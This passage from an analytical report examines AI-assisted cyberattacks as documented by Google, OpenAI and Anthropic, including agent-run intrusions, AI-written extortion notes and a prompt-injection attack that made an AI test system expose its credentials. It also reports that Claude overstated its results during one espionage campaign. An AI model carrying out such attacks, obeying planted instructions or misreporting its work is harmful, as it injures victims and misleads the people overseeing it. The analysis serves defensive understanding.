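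The autumn reports went further. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of a "new paradigm" of "machine-speed intrusions", in which attackers run AI agents designed for security testing. Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

In a year, Google has gone from describing productivity to describing autonomy. Most of this change concerns speed, volume and how much of the work a person still has to do. The November 2025 malware and the May 2026 exploit, the main exceptions, are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI seldom produces new attacks.

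### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case reports can show that something has happened, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues is more useful for that. Anthropic's automated systems and investigators found the accounts. The researchers summarized the activity on each account, extracted the attacker's techniques from the summary and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The count therefore excludes any technique that the summaries left out.

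The table gives some of the results. Lateral movement means getting from the first compromised machine to others on the same network.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

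The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The attackers mainly wanted help building tools and hiding them, and 84.4% of accounts worked on avoiding detection. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, removing data and causing damage together made up only 8.7% of recorded actions.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than inside a live network. That is probably right, but the 6.5% figure doesn't show that the people behind the other 93.5% of accounts moved through networks by hand. An attacker can only move through a network after breaking into it, and many people who write malware never get that far, so the 93.5% includes an unknown number who had no network to move through.

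Some standard parts of real intrusions were also scarce in the data, including attacks on cloud services and on the systems companies use to manage employees' accounts. Attackers may already have had good free tools for these jobs and gained little from using a model. Claude may also have refused these requests more often. The count doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. If refusals were part of the reason, the count understates demand, which attackers might satisfy with another model.

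Criminals could already rent malware, so AI has added attackers only among people who could neither afford to rent it nor write it themselves. The study has no data on what each person could have done without Claude, so it cannot show how many of the 560 accounts belonged to such people.

The mix of activity changed during the year. Guru and colleagues found 12% less tool development and 8.6% less phishing in the second six months than in the first. Looking up accounts on a system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, and automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

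The fall in phishing was only among accounts that Anthropic banned and could describe. It is weak evidence about phishing in general, because almost any language model can write a convincing email, and phishers may have less reason to use Claude than people who need help inside a network. The Chinese-language group that OpenAI banned was already looking into whether it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

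### How Anthropic scores risk

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The meaning of this increase depends on how they measured risk.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm he wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts instead, so the risk is zero if any part is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attacker who lacks one necessary thing will fail.

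This choice can change which of two accounts ranks higher. In the invented example below, the three parts each run from 0 to 1 and count equally, and the totals are out of 100.

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author with no known victim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Petty thief with one known victim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

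The malware author ranks first with adding and last with multiplying. Anthropic wants to catch him before he has a victim, so adding suits its purpose. The researchers also wanted the score to pick up inexperienced users who have no criminal intent but accidentally produce a dangerous program. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

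Because of this choice, the scores cannot be used to measure harm. A rise from 33% to 56% could come from any of the three parts, and it does not mean that more people lost money or data. If Claude became better at the things attackers asked for, the contribution part would rise even if the same people made the same requests and stole no more than before.

A second difficulty is that 33% and 56% are the shares of accounts above the threshold for medium risk in the first and second halves of the year. The median score must therefore have crossed that threshold. When many scores lie close to a threshold, a fairly small general increase will move a lot of them above it, so the jump in the share may look larger than the change in the typical attacker.

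Lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. This is partly because the scoring gives the most weight to lateral movement and similar activities. Still, the attackers Anthropic considers most dangerous used the model inside networks, not only to prepare attacks.

The researchers removed technical sophistication from the risk score and found that sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They take this as a sign that unskilled people can now run serious operations, which would be evidence of more widespread attacks. But the weak correlation could also have another cause. Skilled attackers need less help, so they probably score lower on the model's contribution, and that alone would weaken the link between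 skill and risk.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The increase from 33% to 56% does not establish this, because a share can rise while the total falls.

### Lower costs and the same payoffs

Anthropic's September 2026 report makes a more explicit economic argument than the earlier reports. Anthropic finds the attacks familiar, but argues that AI agents reduce the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving potential payoffs "largely unchanged". In the formula p·v − c, c falls and v stays about the same, which favours cheaper and wider attacks.

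The company has good evidence for the first half of the argument because it could watch the attackers work. It saw attackers complete break-ins in two to three hours and single operators handle dozens of victims at once.

The evidence on payoffs is much thinner, because ransom payments don't go through Claude. Anthropic reports that one group demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim, but this doesn't show whether the victim paid. In another case, Anthropic relied on the attackers' own claim about what they could do to an energy company's equipment. "Largely unchanged" is best read as a reasonable inference from the kinds of crime involved, which were still theft and extortion.

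AI can also increase what a criminal earns from a campaign without increasing what each victim pays. One criminal broke into a software supplier and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. If AI makes it practical to go through all 200 sets of data when a person could have managed only ten, the criminal has many more victims to extort.

Anthropic's judgement is weak evidence against the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that AI would help criminals get more from each victim. If attackers were already using tailored blackmail effectively, the company would probably have noticed them asking Claude to look for secrets. But the prediction depended on falling prices, and it is early to call it wrong.

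Anthropic found that people still choose the targets, review the results and make money from what is stolen. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. Giving AI more autonomy lets an attacker do more in less time, but it does not by itself make an attack more harmful. This fits the older view of cybercrime as a business whose hard parts are not technical.

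The company emphasizes the whole attack chain because it thinks the greater risk is faster and broader operations with fewer resources. It also acknowledges the danger that many commentators worry about, that AI will develop exploits on a large scale, and its own cases partly support that concern. One group's workflow against network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In the earlier formula, this lowers F, the fixed cost of a new attack, and a judgement that payoffs are unchanged does not address that reduction.

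All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The one case on a more capable model was the copying of a model's abilities mentioned earlier. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may well have worked, but someone may also have misused those models without Anthropic noticing.

### Attackers the companies miss

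An attacker appears in these reports only if he used the company's model and the company noticed him. Both conditions affect what the reports can show about whether AI creates new attacks.

OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying some code, that could be part of a crime or of ordinary work. Investigators look for patterns of behaviour they know from earlier crimes. Someone who uses a model to repeat a well-known attack will probably fit one of those patterns, but someone trying a new idea may look like a software developer or a security researcher. The companies are therefore more likely to miss new methods than old ones.

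This bias only partly offsets the effect of Anthropic's choice to publish its most novel cases. That choice affects which of the known attackers the public hears about, but poor recognition can keep the company from detecting an attacker at all. The familiar techniques in Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence that the people it caught used mostly conventional methods, but much weaker evidence about the people it did not catch.

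Some attackers do not use these companies' services. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own computer, so that no company has a record of their requests. OpenAI reported that the Chinese influence programme it had examined emphasised locally run Chinese models of this kind, although two operations in its June report had used ChatGPT anyway, for reasons OpenAI could not determine.

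Attackers probably choose between commercial and open-weight models according to the task. The best commercial models may be more useful for difficult work, which gives skilled attackers a reason to risk a ban. But a group that has found a valuable zero-day has a strong reason not to show it to an American company. Some of the most original work, as well as a great deal of routine spam, might therefore be done with open-weight models, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cannot see it.

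Attackers who use a commercial model often use more than one. If someone plans a campaign with ChatGPT and writes its malware with another company's model, OpenAI will see only the planning and the other company will see only the programming. Each company's records may therefore understate how much of the attack chain a criminal has handed over to AI. Stolen access further complicates the records, because the criminal's requests are mixed with those of the account's real owner.

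Even when a company has found the right person, it usually cannot see what he does outside the conversation. OpenAI could not verify what the Russian-speaking developer did with his code elsewhere, or whether the Chinese-language group went ahead with its plan to automate phishing. Anthropic writes that it cannot see influence operations once they go live, so it relies on other companies' data and public reporting to find out what happened next.

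How much of a hacking attack the company can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. The company can watch a break-in as it happens if an agent is running commands on the victim's network, but if a person asks for a piece of code and leaves, it sees only the request and has to guess the rest. The cases with visible results are therefore mostly those in which AI did a lot, so readers who rely on published break-ins will tend to overestimate how autonomous the average AI-assisted attack is. In the larger set of 832 accounts, only a small minority used Claude for lateral movement.

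The companies also became better at detecting misuse. Guru and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the rise in risk scores, but they do not estimate how much. Suppose the real mix of attackers was the same in both halves of the year, with about one at medium risk or higher for every two below it. For better detection alone to raise the share at medium risk or higher from 33% to 56%, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others.

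Detection is unlikely to have improved that much in six months, so at least some of the change was probably real. The calculation does not rule out a combination of causes, such as moderately better detection and a slightly more capable model. Later comparisons will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has since extended its detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores. A repeat of the study would therefore find more high-scoring accounts even if attackers behaved as before.

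### Alarm, reassurance and commercial interest

The companies that publish these reports also sell AI models, and some sell protection against attackers who use them. Google introduced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post as much about the company's defence product as about the threat. One of the post's headlines was "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which gives customers who believe it a reason to buy the product.

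The findings may still be accurate. Mandiant's investigators are paid by victims who want to know what happened, and a firm that regularly got it wrong would lose work. But Google has little commercial reason to choose the less alarming of two accurate descriptions. "Attackers now collect passwords faster" and "autonomous attacks have arrived" could both describe the six-hour campaign, but the second is more likely to sell security software.

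OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that its models gave attackers no new capability, because this answers the accusation that it made them more dangerous. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The figure may be right, but OpenAI can count users who ask about a suspicious message much more easily than scammers who avoid notice. Even an accurate ratio would not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because a scammer needs only one conversation to write a message that he sends to thousands of people.

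Anthropic has incentives both to play up and to play down the misuse of Claude. Disclosing misuse makes it look responsible, and describing one person running an operation that used to need a team advertises how capable Claude is. But a company would rather not be the source of a new kind of attack, so it is comfortable for Anthropic to find that criminals use AI to make familiar techniques cheaper.

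A company's findings deserve more trust when they go against its interests. Google admitted that AI had brought no major leap in influence operations, which weakens the sense of emergency that helps to sell defences. Anthropic disclosed that customers had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, though it had good reason to wish they had not.

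## Intrusions reconstructed: criminals and state-backed groups

Counts of banned accounts show what attackers asked a model to do, but rarely what happened to their victims. A single operation can show more if investigators have traced it from the choice of target to the theft. Anthropic and Google have described some operations in enough detail to distinguish what the AI did from what people did. Eight of these cover most of the kinds of attacker involved.

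### Extortion notes written for each victim

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, moved through victims' networks and wrote programs designed to get past antivirus software. The criminal gave the agent written instructions on his preferred methods and directed the operation as it ran, but he let the agent make many decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

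He used the stolen data for extortion without locking anyone's files. Claude analyzed the data to suggest how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and staff numbers and threatened it with trouble from its regulators. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also proposed other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people whose details were in it.

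Carlini and colleagues had predicted something similar three months earlier, although the model in this case mostly used company finances rather than private secrets. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid, so the case shows that tailored extortion had become easy to attempt, but not whether it earns more than a standard threat.

Ransomware groups already published the files of victims who refused to pay, and access brokers already estimated the size of the businesses they sold access to, so this was a cheaper version of existing attacks. It also reached more victims if the criminal could not have handled all 17 without AI. Anthropic suggests he could not have, writing that one operator can now have the impact of a whole team, but it gives no evidence of what he had managed before.

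### Passwords from 1.8 million apps

ShinyHunters is a loose collective that steals data on a large scale and threatens to leak it unless the victims pay. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several people it suspects of being affiliates. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's term for attackers who misuse AI.)

One of them, a French speaker, looked for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside their apps. His system ran on ten rented servers, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them and sent the keys that worked to a chat group. This system and a second one that collected access to programmers' accounts got him into most of the companies he is known to have breached.

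AI probably contributed little to the attacker's ability to search 1.8 million apps. He searched them with an existing tool, and an ordinary program can download files all day. A model could have saved him the work of building and maintaining the system, which would make the attack cheaper but would not explain its scale.

AI made more difference once the attackers were inside. An attacker with a working key to an unfamiliar company's systems still has to find out what it gives access to and where the valuable data is. The affiliates, who often didn't understand the victim's systems themselves, gave an agent a general goal and let it explore, write scripts and report back until it had finished. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

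Another attacker was responsible for the theft from about 200 customers of one software supplier. He then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of that work. The tokens let their holder into an account without a password.

In other break-ins the group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he was extorting, through their programs for rewarding people who report security flaws. If true, this was a legitimate way to get paid that he could have thought of without AI.

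Anthropic argues that obscurity no longer protects unusual systems, because a model can make sense of them quickly. If so, AI would have let these attackers reach a wider range of targets. But ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, so for its experienced members AI may mostly have reduced the labour.

### The first criminal zero-day built with AI

The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 targeted two-factor authentication, the second login check that stops a thief who has only a password. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web browser. According to Google, prominent criminals had planned the mass attack together. The Next Web quotes Google's description of the group as having "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so AI had not turned beginners into hackers in this case.

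The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. This is less of a limitation than it seems, because stolen passwords are cheap and plentiful, and the second check makes many of them worthless. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers pay for a new exploit when it reaches many machines that the old one does not. An exploit that made a large stock of useless passwords usable again would meet that condition, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

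The flaw came from an exception a developer had written into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and careless handling of input, and this program had neither problem. Google argues that language models are good at finding such mistakes because they can infer what the developer meant and notice that the code does something else.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was Gemini. The script had a textbook layout, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

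If a person found the flaw, the exploit was still a new method, but AI only made it cheaper to build. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker.

### An exploit builder with nobody supervising

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system, which Google named exploit_agent, that tracks changes to widely used web software. When a maker releases a fix, the system works out which flaw the fix repairs, writes an exploit and runs it against targets. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate everything from research to break-in without a person involved.

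Google found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. The data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state, and the operators' motive is unclear.

By September, Google had not seen any such system used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). That was a large change in two months, but the makers had already fixed the flaws. This makes it cheaper to attack people who are slow to install updates.

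Google also thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on published flaws than to hunt for unknown ones, because a fix narrows the search to a small amount of code. If so, better automation could keep criminals on old flaws. AI may make both kinds of exploit cheaper, but exploits for published flaws still cost less to develop, and they remain profitable as long as many owners delay the update.

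Defenders have little time to respond. In late August 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Security researchers using language models produced working exploits within a day of the flaws' announcement. Four days after the announcement, according to Riley, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that the security firm GreyNoise believes a model helped to write. In one victim's network the attackers gained administrator control within minutes.

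However, exploits written quickly are often bad. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. Agents that run without restrictions also leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that it later gave its highest risk score. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

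A person chose each target, and Claude Code carried out most of the attack. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on further systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

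An operator who spends ten minutes on a four-hour run could in principle supervise 24 runs at once. In practice he would manage fewer, because Claude often overstated its results and someone had to check them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic based its 80 to 90% estimate partly on the number and speed of requests, so the figure may include work that achieved nothing.

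Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested, largely because it succeeded against only "a handful" of its targets. They also fairly criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that other companies could have used to check its account. The success rate is harder to judge, since nobody knows how a team of people would have done against the same 30 organisations, and a spy agency may be satisfied with very few successes. Anthropic confirmed that the group had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies, and saw signs that the group passed this access to other teams for longer operations.

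The attackers used mostly free, publicly available testing tools and little malware of their own. They built their own software to connect those tools to Claude. A state could have paid people to do the same work, so this was a cheaper version of an existing kind of attack.

### Malware that agents rebuild

Attackers have long had to rewrite their malware once a security company recognises it, because the company's products then block it everywhere. Anthropic found that GTG-20006, a Russian group, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if they did, rewrite it until they no longer did.

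As a made-up example, suppose a security company needs two days to recognise each new version of a piece of malware. If a programmer takes a week to write a replacement once that happens, the malware works for two days out of every nine. If AI agents take an hour, it works almost all the time. Anthropic writes that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory". Rewriting malware quickly also does little against security products that look for suspicious behaviour instead of known programs.

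Criminals could already pay a service to disguise their malware repeatedly, so using AI for this makes an existing technique cheaper. The attackers were also experienced. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

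The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. People chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows when needed.

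The hackers also broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular guests. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

### Students looking for unknown flaws

"State-backed" may be too definite a description of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that found flaws in a security product. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group collected material that would interest the Chinese state. But it did its hands-on hacking mainly against companies in China, and Anthropic does not name an agency that directed it. Anthropic thinks the people behind the group probably live in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

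The group set up agents that searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock, even while its members were away. The agents suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested the exploits on copies of the equipment in a laboratory until one worked. This work produced the dozen or more possible zero-days.

Some of these possible flaws may not be real. In Carlini and colleagues' test on browser extensions, only about a third of the model's reports were real flaws. At that rate, a dozen candidates would include about four real ones. The comparison is rough because GTG-10007 used newer models and tested its exploits, so a larger share of its candidates were probably real.

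In its laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in the security product, and it had working exploits for several families of network equipment. It also tried to break into foreign governments' equipment of the same kinds, but Anthropic does not report that these attempts succeeded.

This group could apparently produce new methods of this kind routinely. Anthropic writes that shortages of working exploits and skilled operators used to limit hacking. Two undergraduates and their colleagues seem to have eased both shortages, though one of the students had already interned at a security company.

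### A hacktivist working alone

The case of the French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, shows that one person can use AI both to break in and to work with the stolen data. He chose the targets, and AI agents examined the targets' systems and code and checked one another's findings. He used Claude to write and correct his exploit for the WordPress flaw in a single session.

He took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including some that contained people's political opinions. Elsewhere he took donor and membership lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some from minors. Anthropic estimates the total at 12 to 26 gigabytes.

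He then built a search engine that combined these records with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks, including health identity numbers. He published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the political movement. Publishing private details to harm someone and trading leaked databases are both old practices, but a lone activist would previously have struggled to clean and join so many databases. This was therefore an old kind of attack on a wider scale, with a new method in the WordPress exploit.

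The hacktivist only had to publish the data, while a criminal would still have had to turn it into money. Someone who wants to expose people does not need money mules, pay laundering fees or depend on victims paying, so cheaper hacking leads more directly to harm.

### Have criminals caught up with states?

| Operation | What people still did | Known result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Set the methods and directed the attack | At least 17 organisations affected | Cheaper, perhaps wider |
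| GTG-50014 | Set the goals | Data from about 200 organisations through one supplier | Cheaper and wider |
| Criminal zero-day | Planned the mass attack, perhaps found the flaw | Possibly stopped before use | New method |
| exploit_agent | Built and configured the system | Stolen data, apparently from French websites | Cheaper |
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets and approved the main stages | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Cheaper |
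| GTG-20006 | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Government and defence data stolen | Cheaper |
| GTG-10007 | Carried out much of the hands-on hacking | More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | New method |
| GTG-50029 | Chose targets | At least 14 of 42 targets breached | Wider, with one new method |

Anthropic concludes that AI has given criminals and activists capabilities that only states used to have, and that intent now distinguishes them from states better than sophistication does. The best evidence is how quickly the tools spread. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own software to link an agent to hacking tools. By 2026 anyone could download a public framework that did much the same, and several of the groups Anthropic investigated had done so. Riley reports that one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI, one of these frameworks, to look for weaknesses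 in organisations across Asia between late August and early October.

Anthropic compared a hacktivist, a criminal crew and a Russian espionage group, and found that all of them ran agents against many victims at once. This similarity is limited evidence about attackers in general, because Anthropic could only compare people who used Claude, and people who use the same agent tend to work in similar ways.

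Success rates don't settle the question either. The hacktivist got into a third of his targets, while GTG-1002 got into perhaps a sixth, if "a handful" means about five. But he attacked political parties and small suppliers, whereas the Chinese group attacked technology companies and governments, which usually have better defences, so the difference in success rates reflects the targets more than the attackers.

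States also have a financial advantage over criminals, regardless of skill. GTG-20006 could spend days studying a drone's software because its staff were paid whether or not the software could be sold. A criminal gang has to fund such work from its takings. A state can therefore more easily afford the fixed cost of a new method, and it does not need to profit from it.

This should make state-backed groups more inventive, and there are some signs that they are. Google found that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to look for flaws. But part of their work was on flaws that were already known. A North Korean group, APT45, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them, which gave it a larger stock of exploits for known flaws.

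Other state-linked uses were even more routine. Hackers linked to Russia padded malware with harmless code, apparently from a language model, to disguise its purpose. In one program, the padding checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

Among the eight operations, GTG-10007 found the most unknown flaws, but the hacktivist provided the clearest case of using one successfully against victims. AI seems to have narrowed the gap between weaker attackers and states much more in labour and technical knowledge than in patience and money. Townsend's headline about giving weaker attackers the "reach" of states is therefore more accurate than a claim that they have become equals.

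### Old techniques and new flaws

Anthropic writes that none of the 2026 operations it describes "depended on some entirely novel technique", but in the same document it calls the hacktivist's exploitation of WordPress novel.

The two are consistent if "depended" is taken literally. The hacktivist used the WordPress flaw against at least four websites and got inside at least 14 organisations. If the four sites belonged to different organisations, he entered about ten others by other means, so his campaign did not depend on the flaw. GTG-10007 had been building up a stock of exploits, but Anthropic does not show that the group needed them for its successful break-ins.

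Anthropic's sentence is much less reassuring for a company that relies on updates alone than for one that also monitors its network. With monitoring, a company will see familiar signs after either kind of break-in, such as an unexpected administrator account or a large amount of data leaving at night, and may catch the attacker.

The reports also use the word "flaw" for different things. Many companies write their own websites, and a mistake in one is often unknown until an attacker finds it. GTG-20006 got into live camera streams through weaknesses it found in the streaming services. If every such mistake counted as a zero-day, new methods would have been common long before AI. The flaws that matter most to the claim are in shared software, where one discovery exposes thousands of owners.

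By that standard, three of the eight operations involved a new method: the criminal zero-day, GTG-10007 and the hacktivist. Anthropic's list of familiar weaknesses includes unpatched equipment at the edge of a network, and GTG-10007 was looking for flaws that had no patch yet in much the same equipment. Anthropic's statement accurately describes how attackers have mostly got in so far, but it is a poor guide to what they will do with a stock of unused exploits.

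### How common, and compared with what

The three cases out of eight do not show how often attackers use AI to create new methods, because the companies publicise their unusual cases. Martin notes that Anthropic does not give overall figures for the misuse it detects. Three cases would be alarming among a few hundred serious intrusions, but much less so among hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Attacks by careless people are also easier to reconstruct. The operators of exploit_agent left their server open, and one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his own machine's address and the access codes to his chat channels. A more careful group might have used the same methods, or much better ones, without anyone being able to describe them.

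It is even harder to say what these attackers would have done without AI. Midnight Blizzard, ShinyHunters and the criminals behind the zero-day all had long records, so they would probably have carried out other attacks instead. If a gang broke into four companies a month before it used an agent and six afterwards, the agent accounts for at most two of the six. None of the published accounts includes the attackers' rate of break-ins before they used AI.

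The hacktivist and the students are the most likely to have gained a lot from AI, but there is also the least evidence of what they could do before, because they have no known record.

Banning a gang from an AI model comes closest to an experiment on how much the model helps it. If the gang's attacks then fall sharply, the model was probably doing something the gang could not easily replace. Counting victims before and after the ban would require data from police, insurers and security firms, because the AI company can no longer observe the gang once it closes the accounts. The result would still understate the effect of AI if the gang moved to another model.

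## Attacks on AI systems and theft of access to them

A gang that loses its account with an AI company can keep using the same model through someone else's account. Stealing that access is a crime that could not exist without AI systems, so it is direct evidence against the claim that AI seldom produces new attacks. Criminals have also begun to attack the AI tools that companies install, and to write malware that queries a language model while it runs.

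The claim can fairly be read as covering only what criminals do with AI, which would exclude a thief who steals an AI key with ordinary malware. But a company that now has to protect an AI agent as well as a mail server has a new problem, whatever tools its attacker uses.

If an attack on an AI system would work just as well on something else of similar value, such as a cloud storage account, it is an existing type of crime with a new target.

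### The trade in stolen access

A company's software usually connects to an AI service with a key, a long code that works without a second login check. The service bills the key's owner for all use of the key, no matter who uses it. According to Anthropic, developers often accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals constantly search these places. Brokers sell the stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and switch to a new key when the old one's allowance runs out.

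A thief can also use the key himself. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Stolen keys make other attacks cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that language models were still too expensive for searching stolen emails in 2025, but when an attacker uses a stolen key, the owner pays the bill. The attacker gives up only the money he could have made by selling the key. Suppose, using invented figures, that a key allows $10,000 of use before the owner notices, but a reseller would pay only $500 for it because the owner might cancel it at any time. By using the key himself, the attacker gets $10,000 of computing for $500 in lost income. He also doesn't have to turn the key into cash.

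The theft of AI keys, the best candidate for a new kind of crime, may therefore matter most because it gives criminals cheap access to AI for familiar attacks.

Some criminals instead exploit the demand for cheap access to AI models. Anthropic describes GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic account details, which the group sold to other resellers. A similar operation imitated popular AI programs such as Claude Code. Its malware stayed on the victim's computer and stole the new login when the victim reset a stolen account.

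Selling counterfeit goods and hiding malware in a program are both old methods. Criminals could have run the same scheme with discounted design software. AI contributed a product that many people wanted and found expensive.

Other attackers get access without stealing it. Google reported in May 2026 that one group linked to China had tried to use a script that opens premium AI accounts and cancels them immediately. Another group was pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts to share the cost. This is abuse of free trials on a larger scale, but it also makes the users harder to identify and ban.

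Stealing an AI key is in substance credential theft, though it strictly meets the definition of a new kind of crime. Criminals have long hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense, and a stolen AI key gives them much the same benefit. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems, which is also conventional advice.

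### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads it may carry them out. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that had demanded up to $2.5 million for one victim's data, used prompt injection against a company that sells AI products. The group planted instructions in the company's automated system for running tests in an isolated environment, and the system exposed its credentials, including keys to several AI providers. The group then switched to the stolen keys for its own attacks.

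Next it attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes. Some of the companies may have lost nothing.

Two attacks on targets other than AI systems closely resemble this one. In the first, an attacker types commands into a website's search box and a badly written program passes them to the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, which is much harder to do with a model that reads both as text. In the second, a caller tricks an employee into revealing a password. An employee at the next company may be more suspicious, but agents built from similar software tend to make similar mistakes, so an attacker can use the same trick on them repeatedly.

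Florêncio and Herley argued that people with bad passwords are fairly safe as long as they choose them in different ways. Companies that install the same agent lose the protection that this variety provides.

This technique is a stronger counterexample than the theft of keys, because it depends on how language models work and the usual defences, installing updates and requiring a second login check, would do little to stop it. Like the cloned voice, it was a new method only when attackers first used it. Stealing secrets is an old offence, and GTG-50020's campaign counts as a new kind of crime only because the secrets were keys to AI services.

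The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed. If it had only wanted cheap labour, the keys it already had would have been enough. It may have hoped that a stronger model could do something the available ones couldn't, or it may have expected to sell the access at a high price. Either way, at least one profit-seeking group thought a more capable model was worth a lot of effort.

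### Poisoned tools

AI agents rely on a lot of ordinary software, much of it free and written by strangers. Attackers can hide malicious code in one of these components and wait for companies to install it, which is called a supply-chain attack.

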